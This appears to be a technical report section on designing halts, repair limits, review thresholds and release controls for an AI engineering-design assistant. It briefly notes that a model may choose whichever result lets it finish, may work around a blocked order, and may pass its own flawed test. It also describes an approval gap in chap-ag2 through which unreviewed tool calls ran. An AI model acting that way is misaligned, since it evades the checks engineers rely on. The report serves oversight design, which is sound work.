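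Verifiers probably do improve the pass rate on the final tests, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The 95% credible intervals are 63–84% without verifiers and 83–99% with them, and the experiment covers only one calculation. Every agent used the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, so a model can evidently catch some of its own mistakes when checking is a separate task. Nallathambi and colleagues mention incomplete edits as a typical example. One of the 30 runs with verifiers still failed the final tests, so the verifiers' approval can't replace those tests.

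### When to repair and when to halt

Automatic repair is reasonable when a check identifies a definite fault in the artefact and the repair leaves the requirements, rules and tests unchanged. For example, A3D once chose a number format with too few fractional digits, which caused a 10.5% error in a calculated energy. Comparison with the recorded outputs exposed the error, and a format with more fractional digits fixed it.

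None of these studies tests a full policy for choosing between repair and a halt, so the following one rests on engineering judgement:

| Failure | Response |
|---|---|
| The code doesn't compile, or a file lacks a field whose value is already known | Repair |
| A hole is too close to an edge | Repair |
| The design misses a performance target | Redesign within the approved range |
| A mandatory check crashes or finds nothing to check | Retry with permitted settings, then halt |
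| The specification doesn't define the correct behaviour | Halt |
| The repair would change a load, material value, rule or test | Halt |
| Two checks disagree | Halt |
| The system has used up its repair attempts | Halt |

After any repair, the system should rerun every check, because moving a hole away from one edge can weaken the bracket somewhere else.

A circuit can pass its testbench and fail the formal check without the two tools disagreeing, because the testbench tried fewer inputs. To check for a disagreement, the system can run the formal checker's counter-example in the simulator. If the simulator shows the same difference from the reference, the model can try to repair the circuit. If the simulator doesn't show that difference, the tools disagree about the same input and the system should halt. It should also halt when the solver reports 120 MPa and the formula gives 1,200 MPa,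 because averaging the two would be meaningless and a language model asked to choose between them might pick the one that lets it finish.

The number of repair attempts needs a cap because each attempt gives a wrong design another chance to pass the checks. Unlimited repair is most dangerous on unfamiliar requests that should have caused a halt, because the model rarely gets them right. Suppose the model gets such a request right 5% of the time, and the checks pass every correct design but also 10% of wrong ones. With one attempt, the system releases a wrong design 9.5% of the time. If it retries until a design passes, and the attempts are independent, this rises to 25% with up to three attempts and 52% with up to ten.

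In the A3D experiment, no step needed more than three rounds of verification, so a cap of two repairs per step would not have cut any step short there. Jin and colleagues kept only the first six versions from each of their two repair agents and set a four-hour limit. The simpler agent kept improving on RealBench modules, but the more elaborate one produced more syntax errors as it went on. Two or three repairs seems a sensible starting limit for a bracket. Repairs should be counted per request, so that the model can't reset the count by starting a new design.

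### Mistakes that every check can miss

A check catches only what its rules cover, and the rules themselves can be wrong. CLEARSY's solver stores distances in hundredths of a metre, so the 5 m minimum between balises must be written as 500. If a model wrote 5, the rule would accept balises 5 cm apart. Some early drafts used unscaled values, and the team had to correct them. CLEARSY requires someone other than the author to review each rule, and now applies this requirement to the model's drafts too.

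A model that writes both the design and its test can use the same wrong material strength in both, and the part will pass. A3D's verifiers caught execution errors in a task whose correct outputs were already on record, so their success doesn't rule out this problem. The test should take values such as strength limits from the company's approved materials table, and the model should not have permission to edit the test.

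Even well-separated checks miss an error if they all start from the same misreading. If the model had extracted 1.5 kN from the customer's message instead of 3 kN, the load file, the solver, the stress formula and the round-trip comparison would all have used 1.5 kN. Someone has to compare the design with the customer's message to catch that error.

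## Setting the threshold for a halt

Some of the checks described so far return a yes or no. For example, a cyclic load is outside the bracket assistant's approved range, so the system halts without anyone having to choose a cut-off. But a Mahalanobis distance or a semantic entropy is a number, and someone has to decide how high it can go before the system halts. If the limit is too low, engineers spend too much time reviewing good designs, and if it is too high, the system lets bad designs through.

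Nearly all the evidence on setting the threshold comes from mathematical proofs and from tests on images, exam questions and supply-chain data, rather than from engineering design. The costs and request counts below are invented to show the arithmetic.

### When a halt pays for itself

Let *p* be the probability that a design is unsafe, *E* the cost of releasing an unsafe design, *R* the cost of a review, and *s* the share of unsafe designs that reviewers catch. Releasing the design without a review has an expected cost of *pE*. If the system halts, the company always pays *R*, and the unsafe designs that reviewers miss still cost *p*(1 − *s*)*E* on average. A halt is cheaper when

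*R* + *p*(1 − *s*)*E* < *pE*

which simplifies to

*p* > *R* / (*sE*)

With *R* = $400, *E* = $50,000 and *s* = 0.8, the threshold is 400 / 40,000, or 1%. A design with a 3% chance of being unsafe costs $1,500 on average to release and $700 to halt. At 0.5%, releasing it costs $250 and halting it costs $450.

If reviewers catch only 40% of unsafe designs, the threshold doubles to 2%. It seems backwards that worse reviewers should lead to fewer halts, but a review that misses most faults is worth less money. The designs are no safer, though. At *p* = 3%, the expected cost with a halt rises from $700 to $1,300, so the company would do better to improve its reviews than to settle for the higher threshold. (The 0.8 is an assumption. Evidence on reviewer accuracy comes later.)

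The formula also leaves out the cost of redesigning safe designs that reviewers reject. If reviewers reject 5% of safe designs and each needless redesign costs $2,000, the threshold rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

This reasoning dates back to Chow (1957), which assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings to find the best design for a machine that recognises printed characters. Chow's rule, as engineers now call it, is that a classifier should decline to answer when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from declining. If reviewers caught every unsafe design (*s* = 1), the bracket company's rule would be the same as Chow's, with a threshold of *R*/*E*, or 0.8%.

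The cost of declining can vary from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), so a design that takes a day to review can have a higher threshold than one that takes ten minutes. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't need an exact probability. The bracket company only has to know whether *p* is above 1%, because the decision is the same at 5% as at 50%.

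Chow's rule treats the human as a fixed cost. *Learning to defer*, a newer approach, also considers how good the human is at each case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that a system should hand over a case when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right, if the aim is to minimise total errors. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) allows for both a fixed cost of asking, which corresponds to *R*, and the cost of the expert's errors, which corresponds to *p*(1 − *s*)*E*.

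For the bracket company, this means estimating *s* separately for each kind of fault. An engineer may spot a wrong alloy nearly every time but rarely notice a bad mesh. Even if both faults had the same *p*, *E* and review cost, halting could be worthwhile for the alloy but not for the mesh, which would then need a better automatic check.

Handing over the whole decision can also be wasteful. In *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025), the expert may have information that the model lacks, and a model that receives it can outperform a system that lets either the expert or the model decide alone. If the only doubt about a bracket is whether it will hang near an oven, the engineer can supply the temperature and let the validated tools do the rest.

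### Risk–coverage curves

A company can also choose a threshold without assigning costs to errors. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare three ways to define the problem. The first uses costs, as above. The second sets a maximum error rate for accepted answers and accepts as many as possible. The third sets a minimum share of answers to accept and minimizes the error rate among them. They prove that all three have the same kind of solution, which is to rank cases by expected error and accept those below a cutoff.

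A risk–coverage curve shows the risk and coverage at every possible threshold. Suppose the company ranks 1,000 past designs by warning score, and engineers have since found 16 of them unsafe. Coverage is the share of all designs released without a halt, and the total cost uses the same *R*, *E* and *s* = 0.8 as before.

| Designs halted | Coverage | Unsafe designs released without review | Error rate among those released | Total expected cost |
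|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 16 | 1.60% | $800,000 |
| 50 | 95% | 5 | 0.53% | $380,000 |
| 100 | 90% | 3 | 0.33% | $320,000 |
| 200 | 80% | 2 | 0.25% | $320,000 |
| 400 | 60% | 1 | 0.17% | $360,000 |

Going from 100 halts to 200 catches one more unsafe design. That is 1% of the extra halts, so the company breaks even. The next 200 halts also catch one, or 0.5%, and lose money. This loss is easy to miss if you look at the average, because almost 4% of all 400 halted designs are unsafe, well above the break-even threshold of 1%.

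Capping the error rate at 0.4% or setting a coverage target of 90% would also lead to 100 halts. The bottom rows of the table depend on one or two designs each, so another year's records could easily change the best threshold.

### Reviewing the halts in a 40-hour week

Suppose the system receives 1,000 requests in a week, 20 of them OOD. The detector flags 90% of the OOD requests (its recall) and 5% of the ordinary ones. It causes 67 halts, of which 18 are warranted and 49 are false, and misses two OOD requests. Only 27% of the halts are warranted, despite the detector's 90% recall, because ordinary requests outnumber OOD requests by 49 to 1. If only five requests were OOD, the share would fall to about 8%.

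Statisticians call the expected share of false alarms among all alarms the false discovery rate, as in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). The halts may be justified even at a rate as high as 73%. If just one of the 67 halted designs were unsafe, the unsafe share would be 1.5%, above the 1% threshold.

Review time is the tighter limit. One engineer with 40 hours has about 36 minutes for each halt. That may be enough to compare a load with the customer's email, but not to redo a stress analysis. If hurried reviews lowered *s* from 0.8 to 0.4 at the same cost per halt, each halt would prevent half as much harm. A detector with the same recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would cause about 28 halts, leaving 86 minutes for each.

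Halted designs may have to wait for a reviewer, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds the cost of that wait to the decision. In its model, a system should defer a question to an expert only when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of the delay, both for this question and for later ones. The threshold therefore rises with the backlog. If five designs are waiting and each takes 36 minutes to review, a new one waits three hours. At $50 per hour of delay, the halt costs $550 instead of $400, and the threshold rises from 1% to about 1.4%, before counting the delay to later requests.

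In simulations with exam and maths questions, taking account of the queue greatly reduced costs when experts couldn't keep up. But Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right, and their system has to accept the language model's answer when the queue is full. In a design system, a suspect design should wait instead, or the company should stop accepting requests.

Saketos and colleagues also account for the fact that a system only learns whether an answer was right if an expert reviews it. Suppose the first few designs with a certain warning score all turn out to be safe. If the company then stops reviewing that group, it never finds out that those early results were lucky. Their algorithm avoids this by using a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy until it has enough reviews.

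### Turning a score into a probability

The cost rule requires a probability, but a distance of 22.5 or an entropy of 0.97 bits isn't one. Calibration converts such scores into probabilities that match how often designs are actually unsafe. For example, about 1% of the designs given a 1% chance of being unsafe should turn out to be unsafe. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections if the probability estimates are wrong. Asking the language model for a percentage doesn't solve this, because stated confidence is often too high, according to earlier work that *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reviews.

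Calibrating the threshold to a rate of unsafe designs near 1% takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of designs in a group are unsafe, a company needs 299 independently checked designs from that group, none of them unsafe. Few engineering firms have that many checked designs for each kind of request.

Even with well-calibrated scores, the error rate that results from a chosen threshold is a separate statistical question, as *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) has a simple recipe for it:

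1. Collect past cases with known outcomes.
2. For each possible threshold, count the errors among the cases that the system would have released.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on that error rate.
4. Choose the loosest threshold whose bound is still below the target.

Suppose the bracket company wants an error rate below 1%. With 50 halts, the observed rate in the table is 0.53%, but the 95% upper bound is about 1.1%, so that threshold fails. With 100 halts the bound is about 0.9%, which passes. (Trying several thresholds on the same data weakens the 95% unless the calculation allows for it.)

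### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a range or set of answers that contains the correct one at a guaranteed rate. Suppose a surrogate has made 99 stress predictions that the company has checked against full simulations. The code sorts the 99 errors by size and takes the 90th, say 12 MPa. If the surrogate then predicts 120 MPa for a new bracket, the code reports 108 to 132 MPa, and in the long run at least 90% of such ranges contain the simulated stress. The strength check can use the upper end. The method works for any surrogate, but an inaccurate one gets wide ranges.

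A similar method sets a limit for an OOD detector. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a version that limits false alarms. Suppose the company has warning scores for 199 ordinary past requests that it didn't use to build the detector. For a new request, the code counts how many of these scores, *k*, are at least as high as the new one and calculates

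*p*-value = (1 + *k*) / (199 + 1)

If the system halts whenever this is 5% or less, which means *k* is at most 9, it will halt on no more than 5% of ordinary requests on average. Unlike the limit of 9.21 for the 4 kN bracket, this rule doesn't require the scores to follow a normal distribution.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of past requests the company might have collected. With 199 requests, the actual false-alarm rate of its detector could easily be 3% or 7%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) gives a stricter bound that applies to that particular detector.

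The past requests must also be free of outliers, which usually make the detector less sensitive, as *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains. If ten of the 199 requests labeled ordinary were really odd ones with very high scores, a new request would have to score higher than at least one of them to cause a halt.

A guarantee may also cover something other than what the company needs. The outlier method limits false halts but not missed cases. Another version, conformal abstention, limits the overall chance that the system releases a wrong answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* distinguishes this from the error rate among released answers. With a limit of 1%, a system could release ten wrong designs per 1,000 requests. If it halted on 800 of those requests, the ten would make up 5% of the 200 designs it released.

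### Why the guarantees weaken on unfamiliar inputs

All these guarantees assume that the new case is exchangeable with the past ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same source and could have been any one of them. An OOD request breaks that assumption by definition. The 90% range for the bracket's stress is therefore reliable for familiar brackets, but its reliability for an unfamiliar one is unknown. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that violations of the assumption are very common in practice.

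The guarantee can fail even when no single request is new. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that the hit rate drops when harder cases become more common. Suppose the ranges contain the true stress for 98% of short brackets and 58% of long ones. If 80% of requests are for short brackets, the overall rate is 90%. If a new customer's requests make the split even, the rate falls to 78%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that the guarantee held on familiar medical images but failed when the images or the mix of diagnoses changed.

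When the data shifts, it is hard to predict how much less often prediction sets will contain the right answer. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, trained classifiers for eight supply-chain tasks on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and tested them on data from after July 2020. The prediction sets were supposed to contain the right answer 90% of the time. That rate fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by more than 70 on three others. Standard tests for a change in the data raised an alarm on all eight tasks, but their readings had almost no relation to the size of the drop.

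Lee found that a model's reliance on its single most important input predicted the loss better. The correlation was 0.83 for one type of decision-tree model but only 0.43 for neural networks, and eight tasks is a small sample.

Model confidence can also become a less reliable halt signal as inputs degrade. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that interpret satellite images on increasingly degraded inputs. Discarding the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence helped on clean images. As the images got worse, the benefit shrank to zero, and it turned negative for the most overconfident models because they made their new errors with high confidence.

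Some methods reduce the damage from distribution shift. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that when the language of the questions changed, its method had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities, although the formal guarantee no longer applied. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state more accurate confidence, and much, but not all, of the improvement carried over to new subjects. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, recovered part of the lost hit rate on image tests by making the prediction sets larger. For a bracket, a wider predicted stress range would exceed the strength limit more often and cause more halts.

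Conformal methods are still useful for controlling how many ordinary requests an engineer has to review. They can't show that the system is safe on requests unlike any it has handled before, so they shouldn't replace the approved range.

### Joining several detectors

The simplest way to combine detectors is to halt if any of them raises an alarm. Suppose each detector has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and that their errors are independent. Two detectors together miss only 10% × 10% = 1% of OOD requests, but their false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. For the 1,000 requests, the averages are:

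| Rule | OOD requests caught, out of 20 | False halts, out of 980 | Review time per halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 18.0 | 49 | 36 minutes |
| Halt if either of two raises an alarm | 19.8 | 96 | 21 minutes |
| Halt if any of three raises an alarm | 19.98 | 140 | 15 minutes |
| Halt only if both of two raise an alarm | 16.2 | 2 | 129 minutes |

The second detector adds about 48 halts, of which 3.7% are warranted. If the requests behind those warranted halts would otherwise have led to unsafe designs, the detector is worth adding at a threshold of 1%. The third adds about 44 halts, of which only 0.4% are warranted, so it isn't worth adding at that threshold.

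Even this is optimistic, because detectors tend to miss the same requests. If both miss the same two, the second detector adds 47 false halts and catches nothing new. Real checks can also stop a much larger share of requests than these invented ones, as Shoaib and colleagues' evidence rule did.

A company that halts when either of two detectors fires can keep its total false-alarm rate near 5% by setting each to 2.5%, though each will then miss more. In theory it can do better by adding the two scores together. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for a classifier that should abstain on both hard and unfamiliar inputs. The classifier abstains when a weighted sum of two quantities is too high: the chance of an error on familiar data, and how much more likely the input is to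 be unfamiliar than familiar. Two moderate warnings can then cause a halt that neither would cause alone. If unfamiliarity has zero weight, this becomes Chow's rule, which uses only the chance of an error.

They also prove that relying on confidence alone can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions when an input belongs to a category the model has never learned. A bracket model trained only on static, wind and snow loads has to divide its probability among those three, so it might give a vibrating load a 95% probability of being static.

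The weighted sum requires an estimate of what unfamiliar requests look like. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) prove in *SCOD* that no algorithm can reliably learn a near-optimal rule from familiar data alone without assumptions about the data. Their method also uses an unlabelled mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which a company could collect by saving the requests its system receives. But a bracket company that gets 20 unfamiliar requests a week, all different from one another, will need a long time to collect enough for a useful estimate.

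Violations of the approved range should stay out of the sum and always cause a halt by themselves.

### Harms that nobody can price

The cost rule needs a value for *E*. For a shelf bracket that bends, the company can add up the costs of the replacement, the shipping and the complaint, but for a bracket that holds a lamp above a hospital bed, any figure is a guess. Franc, Prusa and Voracek mention a mild form of this objection: the cost of declining can be hard to state when errors and refusals have different physical units.

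The company only needs to know whether *E* is high enough to justify a halt, which answers part of the objection. If *p* is 0.5%, a halt is worth its cost whenever *E* exceeds 400 / (0.8 × 0.005), or $100,000. A patient's injury would clearly cost more than that, even if the company can't price it precisely.

But *p* is a guess too. If *E* is $10 million, the threshold is 0.005%, or one design in 20,000. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below this, the company would need about 60,000 checked designs without a failure. No bracket maker has that many, and a company's records contain almost no information about *p* for a kind of failure that has never happened. The objection is therefore right for rare and catastrophic harms, because the formula would still produce a precise-looking threshold from two guesses.

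A single threshold based on the average cost of failure can be wrong for every bracket. Suppose 99 of every 100 brackets would cost $5,000 if they failed, and the other would cost $5 million. The average is about $55,000, which gives a threshold of 0.9% for all of them. The right threshold is 10% for the ordinary brackets and 0.01% for the dangerous one, so using the average causes needless halts on the ordinary brackets and releases the dangerous one far too easily. A cap on the error rate has the same flaw, because a rattling shelf and a falling lamp each count as one error.

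### Mandatory review for whole classes of design

The alternative is to send every design in certain classes to an engineer, whatever the detectors report. For the bracket company, these might be brackets that hang above people, support a person's weight or go into a vehicle. This depends on the system putting each request in the right class, so the bracket's intended use has to be a required field, like its temperature.

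In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) similarly argue that a written policy tied to particular tools should determine which of an AI agent's actions need approval, because a model can misjudge what is sensitive or be persuaded to treat a risky action as routine. They tested a system with such approvals on 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and IT operations, using seven models. It blocked 88–91% of the hazardous actions and completed 75–92% of the tasks that the user had already authorised. However, there were only 24 authorised tasks, and none of the tasks involved engineering design. They warn that writing the policy is manageable for a small, fixed set of tools but becomes a serious burden with hundreds.

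If 60 of the week's 1,000 requests belong to a mandatory class, reviewing them costs $24,000. With *p* = 0.5% and *s* = 0.8, the engineer catches about one unsafe design a month, at roughly $100,000 each. That expense is reasonable for preventing a death but not a bent shelf, so the mandatory classes should be narrow. The engineer will also approve nearly every design, which makes it hard to stay alert.

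At 36 minutes each, the 60 reviews take up 36 of the 40 available hours. That leaves four hours for about 63 other halts from the single detector, or less than four minutes each. The company should therefore decide on the mandatory classes first, then set the detector's threshold to fit the remaining hours. If that threshold is much higher than the one the cost rule gives, the company needs another reviewer or has to accept fewer requests.

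## Stopping the run and handing it to an engineer

When a range check fails or a warning score exceeds its threshold, halting the whole run is the most cautious response, but it is often unnecessary. If a customer gives a load as 675 pounds-force, for example, code can convert it to 3.0 kN and continue the run.

### Six possible responses

| Response | What the system does | Bracket example |
|---|---|---|
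| Continue and record | Finishes the job and logs the warning | The beehive scale: an odd request with every value in range |
| Adapt and disclose | Changes how it processes the input and tells an engineer | A load in pounds-force |
| Ask a question | Waits for a fact from the customer | "A pair of brackets for 3 kN" |
| Fall back to a safer method | Replaces a doubtful tool with a slower, validated one | 4 kN at 250 mm, which goes to the full solver |
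| Halt one branch | Stops one design and everything that depends on it | One bracket in an order of three has a cyclic load |
| Halt everything | Stops every run | The materials table contains a wrong strength |

*ACGP-1000*, a 2026 draft specification for supervising AI agents, has a similar scale that ranks how strongly to intervene, from OK through Nudge, Escalate and Block to Halt. A design system also has to determine who or what can resolve the problem, because a customer can confirm a span but usually can't approve a fatigue method.

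Halting a single branch is safe only if the other branches don't share its problem. Suppose a run is designing three brackets and one has to be halted. If the brackets go to different places, the system can finish the other two. If they hold up the same frame, a change to one may alter the load on the others, so all three have to wait. The system therefore needs a record of which jobs used which files and assumptions. Without one, nobody can tell which jobs a fault affects, and the system should halt them all.

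### Choosing a response

Three questions are enough to choose a response in most cases, if the system asks them in this order:

1. **Authority:** is the system allowed to do this job by this method? If the request is outside the approved range, or the fix would change a requirement, the system halts.
2. **Uncertainty:** what would settle the doubt? The system asks the customer for a missing fact, runs a validated tool if a calculation would help, and adapts if a written record gives the answer. If none of these would settle it, the system halts.
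3. **Reversibility:** can the company cheaply undo the next step? If so, the system may do provisional work while it waits. Otherwise it does nothing until it has an answer.

The system should check authority first because high confidence doesn't authorize it to act. Nobody has approved the bracket assistant for fatigue analysis, however high the model's confidence. Reversibility should be the last check because almost every step before the release point is reversible. If the system checked that first, it would rarely stop early, and a wrong load could be in a dozen files by the time it stopped.

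For the pair of shelf brackets, the job is within the approved range and the customer can settle the doubt. Running the solver is also easy to undo. The system can therefore ask whether each bracket carries 3 kN or 1.5 kN, and design both versions in the meantime. If the customer never replies, it issues neither. (The 3 kN version would be strong enough under either reading, but it may be heavier and cost more, so the customer should choose.)

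These rules are a judgement about good practice, and no study has tested them on design work.

### New turbine loads at GKN Aerospace

The best case for adapting comes from GKN Aerospace, which makes jet engine components. As Pradas-Gómez and colleagues describe, the engine manufacturer calculates loads for the whole engine, and GKN checks whether its own part, the turbine rear structure, can carry them. In their test case, a change to a neighbouring component led to a new set of loads. The part's geometry, mesh and analysis method stayed the same, but the new delivery differed from the previous one in four ways:

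| Change | Effect on a conventional script |
|---|---|
| YAML file instead of JSON | It needs a new file reader |
| Imperial units instead of SI | Silent error |
| Connection points named right and left instead of port and starboard | The structural analysis fails later |
| A factor of 1.04 on all forces in one direction | Silent error |

An engineer would probably notice the larger of the two silent errors, in which a script reads pounds-force as newtons and gets 22% of the true force. The 4% error from leaving out the factor is much harder to spot because new loads are supposed to differ from old ones.

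Two engineers did the task separately with the same agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Engineer 1, who had used agents before, pointed the agent to the task description and asked for a plan. The agent read the task, the company's written design practice, the new files and the previous analysis. It then presented a seven-step plan that listed all four changes and how it would deal with each. The agent wrote and ran its script only after the engineer approved the plan. The script produced six load files for the solver, a summary table and a comparison with the previous loads. The engineer inspected the script and the output files before accepting the work.

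Engineer 2 was new to agents and asked the agent to work one step at a time. The agent read the inputs and processed a single load case, and the engineer checked the result before going on. The final output was identical. Working this way takes more of the engineer's attention, but it would expose a mistake in the units after one load case.

In this case, the engineer had a plan to read and some results to check, and the agent passed all ten repeated runs. If the system had halted on every change, an engineer would have had to fix four problems, three of them clerical.

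The evidence is narrow, though. It comes from two engineers and one model, and GKN employs the lead researcher. The task description included the factor of 1.04, so the agent only had to read and apply it. The company also had to write down steps that its experts had been doing from memory. Most importantly for a halt, the documents contained a correct answer for all four changes. Nobody gave the agent a delivery it should have refused, such as one with no units or two conflicting factors. GKN's success therefore doesn't show that the agent would stop when it should, and Liu and colleagues found that other models often fail on conflicting instructions in everyday tasks.

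### When an adaptation needs approval

Adapting can turn a visible failure into a silent one. With the old script, an unfamiliar connection name makes the analysis fail, which delays the work but is safe. If an agent translates the names and swaps the two sides, the analysis runs with the loads on the wrong side of the engine, and no software reports an error. Port means left when facing forward, but a supplier could define "left" as seen from the front of the engine. The GKN agent got this right, but a company shouldn't rely on a model's guess.

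Whether an adaptation needs approval should depend on whether ordinary code can prove it correct:

- **File format.** Code can compare every number in the converted file with the original. The agent only needs to disclose the change.
- **Units.** If the file states its units, the conversion is exact and disclosure is enough. If the agent inferred the units from the size of the numbers, an engineer or the supplier must confirm them.
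- **Names.** An engineer should approve the translation the first time. The company can then store it as a fixed table, which code applies to later deliveries from that supplier.
- **Corrections.** A factor such as 1.04 changes the loads, so an engineer should approve both the factor and its source before the agent uses it.

The engineer also has to check where in the process a correction applies. GKN's procedure selects the load cases that matter most, and raising one force by 4% could change which cases it selects. The agent should therefore apply the correction before the selection.

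Approving a plan covers only the changes it lists. If the agent later finds that it needs another change, such as adding a missing load case, it should send the engineer a revised plan. The engineer still has to check the finished script because a plan describes code that the agent hasn't written yet.

### Enforcing the stop outside the model

A company could instruct the model to stop when a request is outside the approved range, but the model won't always stop.

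Pradas-Gómez and colleagues list several situations in which an agent may return control to the user. One is a roadblock such as a missing permission, but only after the agent has made reasonable efforts to get around it. Those efforts are useful when a file has moved, but the model may not distinguish a blocked order from any other failed tool call, so it may try another route. Current agent software shows each step as it happens, so an engineer can interrupt a run, but only if someone is watching.

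The halt should therefore work even if the model ignores it. The simplest way to do this is to give the model no password or access key for ordering material or issuing drawings. A separate release service holds the keys and acts only on a valid approval for a specific file. It can identify the file by its hash, a short code calculated from the contents. If anyone changes a digit in the drawing, the hash changes and the approval no longer applies.

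The *Agent Governance Protocol* from BIAN, a banking standards body, applies the same principle. An agent needs a signed token to act, no matter who gave the instruction, and a missing or invalid approval blocks the action.

A small gap in what the reviewer sees can defeat this kind of control. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) defines a standard way for people and AI agents to exchange work, reviews and decisions. The software package *chap-ag2* connects CHAP to AG2, a framework for building agents. Up to version 0.3.4, it showed the reviewer only the text of the agent's message. If the message contained a tool call and no text, the reviewer saw nothing, and approving it ran the call. Version 0.3.5 shows the call with its arguments and does not open a review when there is nothing to show.

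The package's documentation warns of another gap with older versions of AG2. A conversation that reaches its maximum number of turns ends on a message that nobody has reviewed, so a program that treats the last message as the approved result would release unreviewed work.

### The halt procedure

When a check calls for a halt, ordinary code should carry out these steps:

1. **Block the release point.** The release service refuses every order, drawing or export from the affected run. This comes first because the other steps take longer.
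2. **Save the state.** The code stores the customer's message, the extracted fields, all files with their hashes, and the versions of the model and tools. The engineer can then see the run exactly as it stopped.
3. **Stop dependent jobs.** If a quoting tool has already read the draft geometry, the code cancels the quote and marks its output as suspect.
4. **Record the trigger.** The code logs the rule that failed, the value and the limit. The model shouldn't write this entry because its summary might leave something out.
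5. **Assign a reviewer.** The case goes to a named engineer with authority over that kind of problem, with a deputy and a deadline.
6. **Wait for a decision.** If the deadline passes, the case goes to the deputy and the halt stays in place.
7. **Rerun the affected checks.** The run resumes only when someone has recorded a decision and the checks pass.

A crash during these steps could leave a run halted with no recorded reason, or restarted with no recorded approval. CHAP prevents this by requiring each change of state and its log entry to succeed or fail together.

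A missing decision must never count as approval. In *chap-ag2*, a tool call doesn't run if nobody decides on it within the time limit. The package also withdraws the review, so a late approval can't apply to a run that has already continued. With the tool-approval feature for newer versions of AG2, the call also doesn't run if the reviewer rejects it or abstains.

CHAP allows an agent to ask a short question with a default answer, which applies if nobody responds by the deadline. In one of its examples, a personnel assistant asks whether adoptive parents get the same leave as biological parents, and the default is to treat the request case by case. That default is reasonable because it is the cautious option. For the shelf brackets, the default has to be "do not proceed", because a default of 1.5 kN would become the load if nobody answered.

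Resuming sometimes means going back several steps. Suppose an engineer corrects the load file that contained 300 N instead of 3,000 N. The system had already trimmed the bracket to suit the smaller load, so it has to size the part again before it repeats the stress analysis. Any earlier approval of the drawing lapses because the file has changed. Bracket calculations take little computing time, so the system may as well rerun every check. With airflow simulations that take 30 core-hours each, it is worth recording which results depend on which inputs and repeating only the results that the correction affects.

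### Abstained, invalid or no problem found

A run can end without a usable design for several reasons, and the record has to keep them apart from a genuine pass:

| Outcome | Meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | The model or a rule declined the case | An engineer decides |
| Invalid output | The response was in the wrong format or incomplete | Retry within the limit, then halt |
| No response | A tool, model or reviewer ran out of time | Retry the tool or model, or pass the case to the deputy |
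| No problem found | Every mandatory check ran and passed | Continue |

In CHAP, Shahid and colleagues require a deliberate abstention to be distinguishable from silence, a timeout, a failure and a low-confidence answer. The agent also gives a category for its abstention, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or a limit of its authority. An abstention on the cyclic-load bracket would fall under the last category.

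The most dangerous mistake is treating a check that failed to run as one that passed. CLEARSY's solver returns NONE when a rule has nothing to check, but a program that crashes may leave an empty list of violations, which looks like a pass. Every check should therefore start as "not run" and change to "passed" only when the program reports what it examined, for example "4 holes checked, 0 violations".

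Separate outcomes also help the company fix the right problem. If 30 of the week's 67 halts were actually caused by badly formatted responses, changing the OOD threshold wouldn't remove them, but a better file reader might.

### What the engineer receives

An engineer who has about 36 minutes for each halt can't spend half that time finding out what happened. CHAP illustrates what a useful alert contains with an invented example from a drug factory. A monitoring agent reports that the pressure difference in a sterile enclosure fell to 8.2 millibars for six minutes, below the minimum of 10.0. The report identifies the sensor, the exact times, the batch and the applicable procedures. The person who later releases the batch signs a separate record of the cause and the corrective action.

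For the request for a 3 kN cyclic load at 150 °C, the review package could look like this:

| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Whether to design this bracket, and by which method |
| Customer's message | The original text, with "cyclic" and "150 °C" highlighted |
| Extracted fields | 3 kN, cyclic, 180 mm, 150 °C, 6061-T6 |
| Trigger | Load type is cyclic (approved: static); temperature is 150 °C (approved: −40 to 80 °C) |
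| Kind of stop | Outside the approved range, found by ordinary code |
| Work so far | No geometry or stress analysis |
| Known material data | Typical yield strength of 276 MPa at room temperature and 214 MPa at about 150 °C after long exposure; fatigue strength of about 97 MPa at room temperature for 500 million fully reversed cycles |
| Missing information | Number of cycles, whether the load reverses, time at 150 °C, fatigue strength at 150 °C, and what happens if the bracket fails |
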